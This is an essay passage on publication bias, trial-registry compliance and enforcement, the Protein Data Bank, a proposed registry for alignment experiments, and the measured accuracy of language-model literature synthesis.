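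Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared the first hypothesis in 71 registered reports with the first hypothesis in 152 ordinary psychology papers. The data supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Psychologists can't plausibly be right 96% of the time, especially with small samples, so the ordinary literature must be leaving out a lot of failures. But some of the gap may exist because researchers choose registered reports for claims they doubt, for instance when they try to replicate someone else's finding.

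*Preregistration in practice* describes two other comparisons that found smaller gaps. Both covered all preregistered studies (those whose authors recorded their plans in advance), including some registered reports.

| Comparison | Positive results with a plan recorded in advance | Positive results without one |
|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues (registered reports only) | 44% | 96% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | 64% | 79% |
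| Toth and colleagues | 48% | 66% |

One likely reason is that authors can register a plan and still leave the study unpublished if it fails, whereas a registered report is guaranteed publication. But the teams also chose their ordinary papers differently, and Schäfer and Schwarz found effects of similar size in registered reports and other preregistered papers. So it isn't clear how much the promise of publication adds to registration.

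### A law that many sponsors ignored

Registration is of limited use if researchers never add their results. A 2007 US law requires the organisation responsible for certain trials (the sponsor) to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. Clear rules took effect only in 2017. Under these rules, the US Food and Drug Administration can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day.

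*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) used a download of the whole registry to identify 4,209 trials with results due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results on time for 40.9% of these trials and eventually for 63.8%, leaving 1,523 with no results. The on-time rate stopped improving in mid-2018. US government bodies did worst, reporting 31.4% of their own trials on time.

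Later figures show little change in how often trials report on time. By September 2022, results were due for 13,914 trials, and the yearly on-time rate had stayed between about 37% and 41%. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 took more than a year on average to post results. Fewer trials may now be missing results altogether. The FDA announced in April 2026 that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results, compared with 36.2% in DeVito and colleagues' data. But the agency used its own method to decide which trials the law covers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

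Companies tend to comply better than universities and hospitals. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports that 69% of private trials completed in France in 2021, but only 21% of public ones, had results in a registry within three years. Tidmarsh, in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, suggests that large companies do better because they have departments that handle regulatory paperwork. So results may often be missing because nobody had the job of posting them, rather than because somebody wanted to hide them.

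### What enforcement changed

FDA warning letters seem to get the sponsors who receive them to report missing trial results. Craven (2021), in *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov reporting requirements*, describes an investigation by Reshma Ramachandran of Yale and colleagues, who obtained the letters through a freedom of information request. After a letter about missing results, sponsors took a median of 22 days to submit them. The investigation had no comparison group, but these sponsors had already missed their deadlines, so probably few of them were about to report anyway.

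The FDA has sent very few letters. Ramachandran's team found only 58 from 2013 to April 2021, none to federal agencies. By April 2026 the total had reached 232, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. That is about 18 a year. At that rate, the FDA would need well over a century to send a letter about each of the more than 3,000 trials that appeared overdue or incomplete in March 2026. It instead sent reminders to over 2,200 companies and researchers at once. The reminders were weaker than the usual warning letters, and the agency hasn't yet published how many recipients responded.

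A sponsor who ignores a warning letter may get a formal notice of noncompliance. The FDA sent the first in April 2021. The on-time rate was 40.7% before that and 42.3% afterwards. FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page listed eight notices by mid-2026 and showed no fines. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports two more in October.

When the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM) asked the FDA to send at least 250 warning letters a year, the agency agreed that the letters were very effective but refused to commit to a number (FDA, 2024). It explained that software can't reliably tell which trials the law covers, so staff have to check confidential documents by hand. To impose a fine, the agency must also gather evidence, find witnesses and possibly go through a hearing and two rounds of appeal. *Reporting bias in clinical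 trials* reports that sponsors had theoretically accrued over $5 billion in fines.

Public pressure alone has had a modest effect. UAEM contacted sponsors with many overdue trials, and its *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) reports that compliance at 39 of them rose by an average of 2.17% in about three months. Some sponsors improved noticeably and others got worse. Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell how much of the rise the campaign caused.

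The registry has been useful even with poor compliance. Because the trials were registered, DeVito and colleagues could count the missing results and rank sponsors, which researchers can't do in a field without a registry.

### The Protein Data Bank

Some shared databases hold finished results instead of plans. The most successful is probably the Protein Data Bank, which opened in 1971 with seven structures and now holds more than 200,000. Each entry lists the positions of the atoms in a protein or similar molecule, usually worked out from X-ray or electron microscope data. Anyone can download in minutes a structure that may have taken a laboratory months or years to work out.

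At first, many biologists published a structure without depositing its coordinates, so other groups couldn't check it or build on it. Journals and funders gradually made deposit a condition of publication, mostly in the 1980s and 1990s. An editor can enforce the rule by asking for the entry's identification code. It also helps that authors must deposit their data while they still want the journal to publish their paper, whereas a trial sponsor's results are due after the trial ends, when the sponsor may have nothing more to gain from it.

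The database became the basis for work its founders couldn't have planned. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, learned to predict a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence by training on the database's entries. In 2020 it far outperformed its rivals in CASP, a contest to predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet released. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold also needed large collections of protein sequences and new machine-learning methods, but it would have been very hard to build without thousands of laboratories' results in one consistent format.

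A shared database mainly helps a field reuse its results. The Protein Data Bank, for example, doesn't solve publication bias. It has few records of proteins that laboratories tried and failed to analyse, and it has always had relatively few of the types that are hard to crystallise. A registry mainly helps a field notice gaps like these.

### What alignment researchers could register

An alignment registry could cover at least three kinds of work:

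- Before a company tests a new model for dangerous behaviour, it could list the tests it plans to run and the results that would worry it. If it registered 40 tests and published 32, outsiders would know to ask about the other eight.
- Before training models to see whether a method reduces deception, a team could record the method, the main measure and the number of runs. A team that tries 20 sets of prompts and reports the best one has the same problem as the 20 trials of a useless drug.
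- Before repeating a published experiment, a team could register the attempt. Readers would then learn of it even if it failed and nobody wanted to publish it.

Nobody seems to have set up a public registry for alignment experiments, but there are partial precedents. At a NeurIPS workshop in 2020, reviewers judged machine-learning proposals before anyone ran the experiments. Anthropic's automated researchers had to describe each method before they saw its results. Under Navaie's code, researchers would preregister their hypotheses, but Navaie doesn't propose a registry. Lan and colleagues propose an interpretability platform that would collect failed attempts, but people would report them afterwards.

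A shared database of results would be easier to start than a registry, because researchers could contribute work they have already finished. It could hold the transcripts and scores from each evaluation, with the exact prompts and model version. But unlike protein structures, which stay useful for decades, test results lose much of their value when a company replaces the model. The prompts, methods and trained model organisms might stay useful longer.

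### Obstacles

Companies don't want to reveal a model before they announce it, and a registered list of tests could show what it can do. A company could instead seal its entry by publishing a short code computed from its test plan. The code reveals nothing about the plan but would no longer match if anyone changed a word. After the model's release, the company would publish the plan, and anyone could check it against the code. The registry would need a deadline for opening every entry, since a company could otherwise seal ten plans and reveal only the one that went well.

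Medicine has made similar compromises, with some drawbacks. Sponsors can get permission to delay reporting results for products not yet on the market, and 666 of the trials DeVito and colleagues examined had this permission. ClinicalTrials.gov also keeps some commercial details confidential, so the team sometimes couldn't tell whether the law covered a trial.

Dangerous details seem easier to handle. A registry entry could say that a team will test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon, but leave out the test questions. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure and a procedure for deciding disputes about hazardous information. Someone independent would still have to see the hidden material, because otherwise companies could hide embarrassing results by labeling them dangerous.

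Much alignment research is exploratory, particularly in interpretability, where researchers often don't know what they are looking for until they find it. Making them register a hypothesis first would produce either worthless entries or less exploration. Some evidence suggests that advance plans needn't make research dull. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar subjects. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and about the same for novelty and creativity. But the papers came from psychology and neuroscience, and the researchers who wrote the registered reports had chosen that format. It would make more sense to let alignment researchers explore freely and register only the experiment that tests what they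 found.

Cheap experiments are also easy to register dishonestly. A drug trial takes years and involves many patients and doctors, so a sponsor would struggle to run one in secret and register it afterwards. An alignment researcher can fine-tune a small model in an afternoon, see the result and then register it as a prediction. Automatic records of every run, like those Liu and colleagues' system compiles, would make this harder. Without them, registration is probably most reliable for work that is expensive or involves several organisations.

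The hardest problem is getting people to take part. A company that registers its tests exposes its failures while its rivals keep theirs private, and Navaie expects the first to adopt stricter standards to face a similar disadvantage. No regulator runs a public registry of this kind. Companies that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI send regulators a report on the safety of their most advanced models, including evaluations, but they don't have to publish it in full. The American experience also suggests that a legal duty achieves much less when the regulator rarely enforces it.

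The main machine-learning conferences have more power over academics. They could refuse a paper that reports a large confirmatory experiment without a registration number, much as journals refuse a protein structure without a code from the Protein Data Bank. But they publish little research on control or model organisms, and they can't make a company register its experiments if it doesn't need their approval. Funders could set a similar condition for grants.

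Replications seem the best place to start a registry. The claim and usually the method are already public, so secrecy is less of a problem, and the team knows in advance what it is testing. It would also list successful replications, which the Alignment Journal doesn't plan to publish.

The journal's organisers are less worried about publication bias in alignment research. When a reader asked whether they would accept papers on the basis of the planned experiment, one replied that this was probably a low priority, because he expected theoretical and conceptual work to suffer less from publication bias than experimental psychology or economics. He compared the idea to preregistering numerical mathematics papers and invited evidence that alignment has a serious problem with publication bias.

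He is probably right about theorems, since a valid proof remains valid however many failed attempts preceded it. But the journal also accepts experiments that test theoretical claims. These are as open to selection as any other experiments, and a significant result means much less if it is the best of 20. Nobody seems to have measured publication bias in alignment. Scheel and colleagues' method would be easy to copy by taking a random sample of experimental alignment papers and counting how often the data supported each paper's first hypothesis.

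## How accurate automated literature synthesis is

A language model could do that count of alignment papers in an afternoon, but the result would be useful only if the model read the papers accurately. Researchers measure accuracy in at least four ways:

- *Coverage*: how many of the relevant papers the system finds.
- *Existence*: whether the papers it cites are real.
- *Support*: whether each cited paper backs the claim attached to it.
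- *Weighing*: whether the summary as a whole gives a sound account of the evidence, including its weaknesses.

A system can do well on one measure of accuracy and badly on another. For example, models that can search rarely invent papers now, but they still quite often cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't support.

### A year of AI safety papers

AI safety researchers have tried automated synthesis on their own literature. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third annual edition of the map Gavin began, covers the twelve months to 30 November 2025. It sorts about 800 links into about 70 research agendas, or lines of work with shared aims and methods.

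The team collected over 3,000 links to choose from. They took every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, every paper by about 120 safety researchers, every Alignment Forum post, and several other people's reading lists. (Elsewhere they give the totals as more than 2,000 links collected and about 700 kept, so the numbers are approximate.)

They collected about 300 links by hand, then wrote software to collect the rest and had a language model discard irrelevant links and assign the others to agendas. They gave the model one simple task at a time and watched the results closely. The model still systematically left out relevant work, so they went through the links and reclassified them by hand.

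However, this manual pass covered only the links the model's filter had let through. The team describes the filter as conservative, which presumably means it kept borderline papers, and they added many links themselves. But they don't report how many relevant papers the filter discarded, and they warn readers not to treat a paper's absence as strong evidence that it is irrelevant.

The model was also poor at organising the field. The team asked it to revise their categories to fit the new papers and also tried automated clustering, but neither worked very well, so they drew up the categories themselves. This is a significant failure because a newcomer probably needs good categories more than a complete list of papers.

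After publication, a commenter from AE Studio found mistakes in the review's section on the company's research. All three outputs listed there had invented titles, although the links led to real work. The section also listed an invented critique with a placeholder web address. The commenter suspected that a language model had made these up. The team told another reader that they had written the review themselves and used models only for specific tasks. One of those tasks was extracting details about each paper, which may be where the invented titles came from.

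The team had asked ten friends to review the draft and 50 safety researchers to check the parts closest to their expertise, but the mistakes remained. The person who caught them already knew what AE Studio had published. Nobody seems to have checked the other sections in the same way, though it wouldn't take long. If someone checked 100 random entries and found no mistakes, the true error rate would probably be below 3%.

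Arb Research estimates that the field is growing by around 20% a year. At that rate, a list of 800 links would grow to about 1,660 in four years. If the literature instead doubled every year, as the number of safety papers at the main conferences roughly has, the list would reach that size in about a year. Arb expects that a list this detailed will eventually be impractical to make by hand, even with help from models, and is considering a version that updates continuously.

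### Finding the relevant papers

Medical researchers can test coverage more rigorously because they can check a system's selections against the studies included in published systematic reviews. Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, tested a system called otto-SR on 32,357 records from five reviews. Both otto-SR and graduate-level researchers had to identify the studies that the original reviewers had included after reading the full texts.

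Otto-SR found 96.7% of the relevant studies and the researchers found 81.7%. But Elicit, a company that sells a competing tool, reports that two human reviewers working together find 98% when they screen abstracts. To see how these figures fit together, imagine a search that returns 10,000 records, of which 100 are relevant:

| Who screens | Relevant studies found | Irrelevant records kept |
|---|---|---|
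| Otto-SR | 97 | 208 |
| Researchers in the otto-SR test | 82 | 188 |
| Elicit's tool, abstracts only | 97 | 693 |
| Two human reviewers, abstracts only | 98 | 3,069 |

The two reviewers miss very little because they keep almost a third of the irrelevant records and decide only after reading the full texts. The researchers in the otto-SR test kept far fewer, so they lost more of the studies they needed. The machines' main advantage over a careful pair of reviewers therefore seems to be that they save reading, not that they find more studies.

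Cao's team then used otto-SR to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, starting from 146,276 records. In the typical review, it wrongly excluded no studies. Across all 12, it found 114 eligible studies, compared with the 64 in the original reviews. With the new data, the results of two reviews became statistically significant and the result of one lost significance. According to an earlier version of the abstract, reproduced in infoDOCKET's *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025), the work took two days and would traditionally take about 12 work-years.

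This is probably the strongest evidence for automated synthesis, but Cochrane's reviewers did not necessarily overlook all 50 studies, because some may have come out after the original searches. Two people also reviewed every discrepancy, so the corrected results depended on human checking as well as automation. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, the developers had not released the system to the public as of 2026, which makes it hard for outsiders to test it on reviews they choose.

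Coverage would probably be worse in alignment, where terms and venues vary much more than in reports of drug trials. In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) found that their system, PaperQA2, located the right paper more often when it could follow citations from papers it had already found. Following citations would help less with Alignment Forum posts, because citation databases may miss the links in them.

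### Invented citations

Language models used to invent most of their references when they worked from memory. Asai, He and colleagues (*OpenScholar*, 2024) asked several models to answer research questions and list their sources, then looked up the titles. GPT-4o had invented 79% of its references in computer science and 95% in biomedicine. Two Llama models did about as badly or worse.

OpenScholar, the system Asai's team built, cited no made-up titles. It first retrieves passages from a store of 45 million open-access papers, and each citation has to point to one of those passages, so the model has little opportunity to invent a title.

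Some 2026 models with search tools come close to that record. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gave three open-weight models unsolved biomedical questions and access to ten research databases, then checked the 4,863 citations in their answers. Only about 35, or 0.7%, didn't exist. DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6 invented fewer than one in 200. GLM-5.1 gave far fewer citations but invented about 15% of them, mostly clinical trial registration numbers that it recalled from training instead of looking up.

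Jeong's first count of invented citations was more than ten times too high because the checking software recorded papers as missing when databases temporarily refused requests. Other high counts of invented citations could contain the same mistake.

But rates are not always low. IntuitionLabs (2026) cites a 2026 preprint, GhostCite, in which 13 models invented between 14% and 95% of their citations. Jeong mentions a study of mathematical writing in which about 54% of references were fake. The rate evidently depends heavily on the model and the task, so one system's rate is a poor guide to another's.

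Invented citations are at least easy to catch, because software can look up every one. The software has to compare titles as well as follow links, because the three invented titles in the AE Studio section had working links.

### Real papers that don't support the claim

One model-generated answer that Jeong examined included the claim that a vaccine remained about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19. The figure was roughly correct, but the citation linked to an ophthalmology study that never mentions a vaccine. A reader who saw that the link worked might well have trusted the citation.

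To measure how often this happens, Jeong had two language models, GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7, judge from each real paper's title and abstract whether it supported the claim. The table gives the share of these papers that each model judged not to support the claim.

| Model that wrote the answers | Real citations | GLM-5.1's verdict | Opus 4.7's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 13.1% | 7.6% |
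| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| All three | 4,649 | 15.9% | 10.6% |

Even by the more lenient judge's count, citations that didn't support their claims were about 15 times as common as invented ones. GLM-5.1 rated its own citations the worst, so its ratings don't seem biased in its own favour.

The main doubt is whether the models' judgments were right. They agreed fairly well with each other (a kappa of 0.76), but much less well with those of people who spot-checked some citations (0.29 and 0.51). The spot-checkers weren't medical experts and flagged fewer citations than the models did. Using only abstracts doesn't seem to have distorted the result, since a check of 149 citations against the full texts gave a rate of 16.1%. Jeong treats the overall rate as an estimate until experts have checked it.

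The first judge found that only 37% of the citations fully supported their claims and 47% partly supported them, although Jeong elsewhere gives 28% for partial support. A citation may count as partial support because the claim is slightly broader than the evidence, which is a common way for a summary to mislead.

Jeong's audit didn't cover the citations of the leading closed models, which may do better. But it included reference answers that a language model had written to help with grading. Nearly all the citations in those answers existed, but about 74% of them didn't support the claim. Jeong refused to use the answers as an answer key because models would then have earned points for repeating the errors.

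Skarlinski and colleagues used PaperQA2 to write 240 encyclopedia articles about human genes, at about $4.50 and eight minutes each. Human experts then graded 375 statements from these articles and the matching Wikipedia pages, without knowing which source each came from. They found that 13.5% of PaperQA2's statements had a citation that didn't support them, compared with 24.9% of Wikipedia's. PaperQA2 also made fewer than half as many reasoning errors.

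Wikipedia is a rather low standard for this purpose. Volunteers write it, and a researcher who wanted to know about a gene would more likely read a specialist's review. The comparison shows that a 2024 system could beat a widely used reference work, but not that it could match an expert.

### Weighing the evidence

Even if every citation in a review is real and supports its sentence, the review can still mislead by giving a weak study as much space as a strong one or by leaving out doubts about the findings.

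Asai and colleagues came closest to testing the overall quality of automated syntheses against experts' work. PhD students and postdocs wrote answers to 108 research questions, spending nearly an hour on each. Other experts then compared these answers with machine-written ones. They preferred the answer from OpenScholar running on GPT-4o 70% of the time, and the human's 23% of the time. They preferred the answer from GPT-4o without retrieval only 32% of the time.

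OpenScholar's answers were more than twice as long as the human ones, which could have impressed the judges. So the team shortened 50 of them to about the length of a human answer. Judges still preferred the shortened answers or called it a tie in 75% of cases, so length doesn't explain the result.

But the judges spent only about five minutes on each comparison, too little time to check many sources. Of the 59 explanations the team analysed, 29% mentioned how much the answer covered and 9% mentioned its citations. Some judges complained that OpenScholar cited outdated or unrepresentative papers. The experiment is good evidence that researchers find such answers useful, but weaker evidence that the answers are right. Nature Asia (2026), announcing the published version of the study, reports that the team doesn't think such systems can fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

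Machine summaries can *overgeneralise*, applying a result more widely than the study justifies. For example, "this training method reduced deceptive answers in two small models" might become "this training method reduces deception". *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain such broad conclusions. Asking the models to be accurate didn't solve the problem.

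Those models are now old, so the fivefold figure is out of date. The fault still matters for alignment, where the meaning of a result often depends on the experiment's conditions. A citation check could easily miss a dropped condition, because the cited paper does address the claim.

Synthesis should also reveal where studies disagree. Skarlinski and colleagues used PaperQA2 to compare claims from 93 biology papers with the rest of the literature, and it reported an average of 2.3 contradictions per paper. Experts who read its reasoning agreed with 70% of the contradictions they checked. In a separate test, experts judged a mixture of claims from the same passages without seeing PaperQA2's reasoning. They agreed with its judgments only 60% of the time, and with each other's 76% of the time. The contradictions it rated with the most confidence were also no more likely to be correct. Such a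 tool could give alignment researchers useful leads, but somebody would have to check them.

Jeong's questions test a related skill, describing honestly what nobody knows yet. One is whether treatments aimed at the brain's waste-clearance system can slow Alzheimer's disease. A good answer explains the biological target and states that no such treatment has entered a trial for the disease, without calling any of them proven. Newcomers to a field need a similar kind of answer.

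On 657 of the hardest questions, GPT-5.5 earned at least half the available marks 67% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 49% and Gemini 3 Pro 37%. Jeong selected questions that three weaker models had failed, and language models wrote and applied the marking scheme, so the scores are more useful for comparing models than as absolute grades. Search helped surprisingly little, since GPT-5.5 still reached that mark 61% of the time without it. On some of the hard questions, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4 often didn't search.

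Newer models have replaced these and may do better. But even a model that answers such questions well could struggle to pick out the key findings of a large literature, and a review that buries those findings doesn't serve its main purpose, even if every sentence in it is true.

### Four errors in two hundred claims

Even a very accurate system will make some mistakes in a long review. If 98% of its claims are right, a review with 200 claims contains about four errors. The table assumes that errors occur independently.

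| Claims that are right | Expected errors in 200 claims | Chance that the review has none |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 32 | almost zero |
| 98% | 4 | 1.8% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |

The first row is roughly Jeong's overall rate for unsupportive citations, if each claim has one citation. A claim with a bad citation may still be true, as the vaccine figure was, so the row probably overstates the number of false statements. Errors may also cluster, as they did in the AE Studio section, which would leave more reviews free of errors but put more errors in each of the others.

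Finding the four errors takes much longer than producing them. At five minutes per claim, a reader would need almost 17 hours to check all 200. Checking a random 20 would take under two hours, but would give her only a 35% chance of finding any of the four.

The people most likely to notice an error in a review are those who wrote the misreported paper or already know the subject well, but they need the review least and may never read it. A newcomer would probably miss the error. If the next review draws on this one instead of the original papers, it will repeat the four errors and add about four of its own.

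Human reviewers make many mistakes too. Cao and colleagues also had graduate-level researchers copy data from published studies, and 79.7% of their entries were correct, compared with 93.1% of otto-SR's. At those rates, the researchers would make about 41 errors in a review with 200 entries, and otto-SR would make about 14. A system that made only four would be a great improvement on both.

People and machines may also fail in different ways. Skarlinski and colleagues tested PaperQA2 on 248 multiple-choice questions whose answers appear deep inside biology papers. Nine people with biology training, or studying for a PhD, had about a week and a cash incentive to answer a share of them. PaperQA2 got roughly 66% right and 12% wrong, and declined to answer 22%. The people got about 68% right and 24% wrong, and left 8% unanswered. They were right about as often as PaperQA2 but guessed more, and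 in a literature review a wrong answer usually does more harm than an admitted gap.

Careful human reviewers reduce errors by having two people extract the same data separately and compare results. If each person gets 2% of entries wrong and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on only one entry in 2,500. Two language models can check each other the same way for very little money, but they will catch fewer errors if they were trained on similar data and tend to misread the same sentences.
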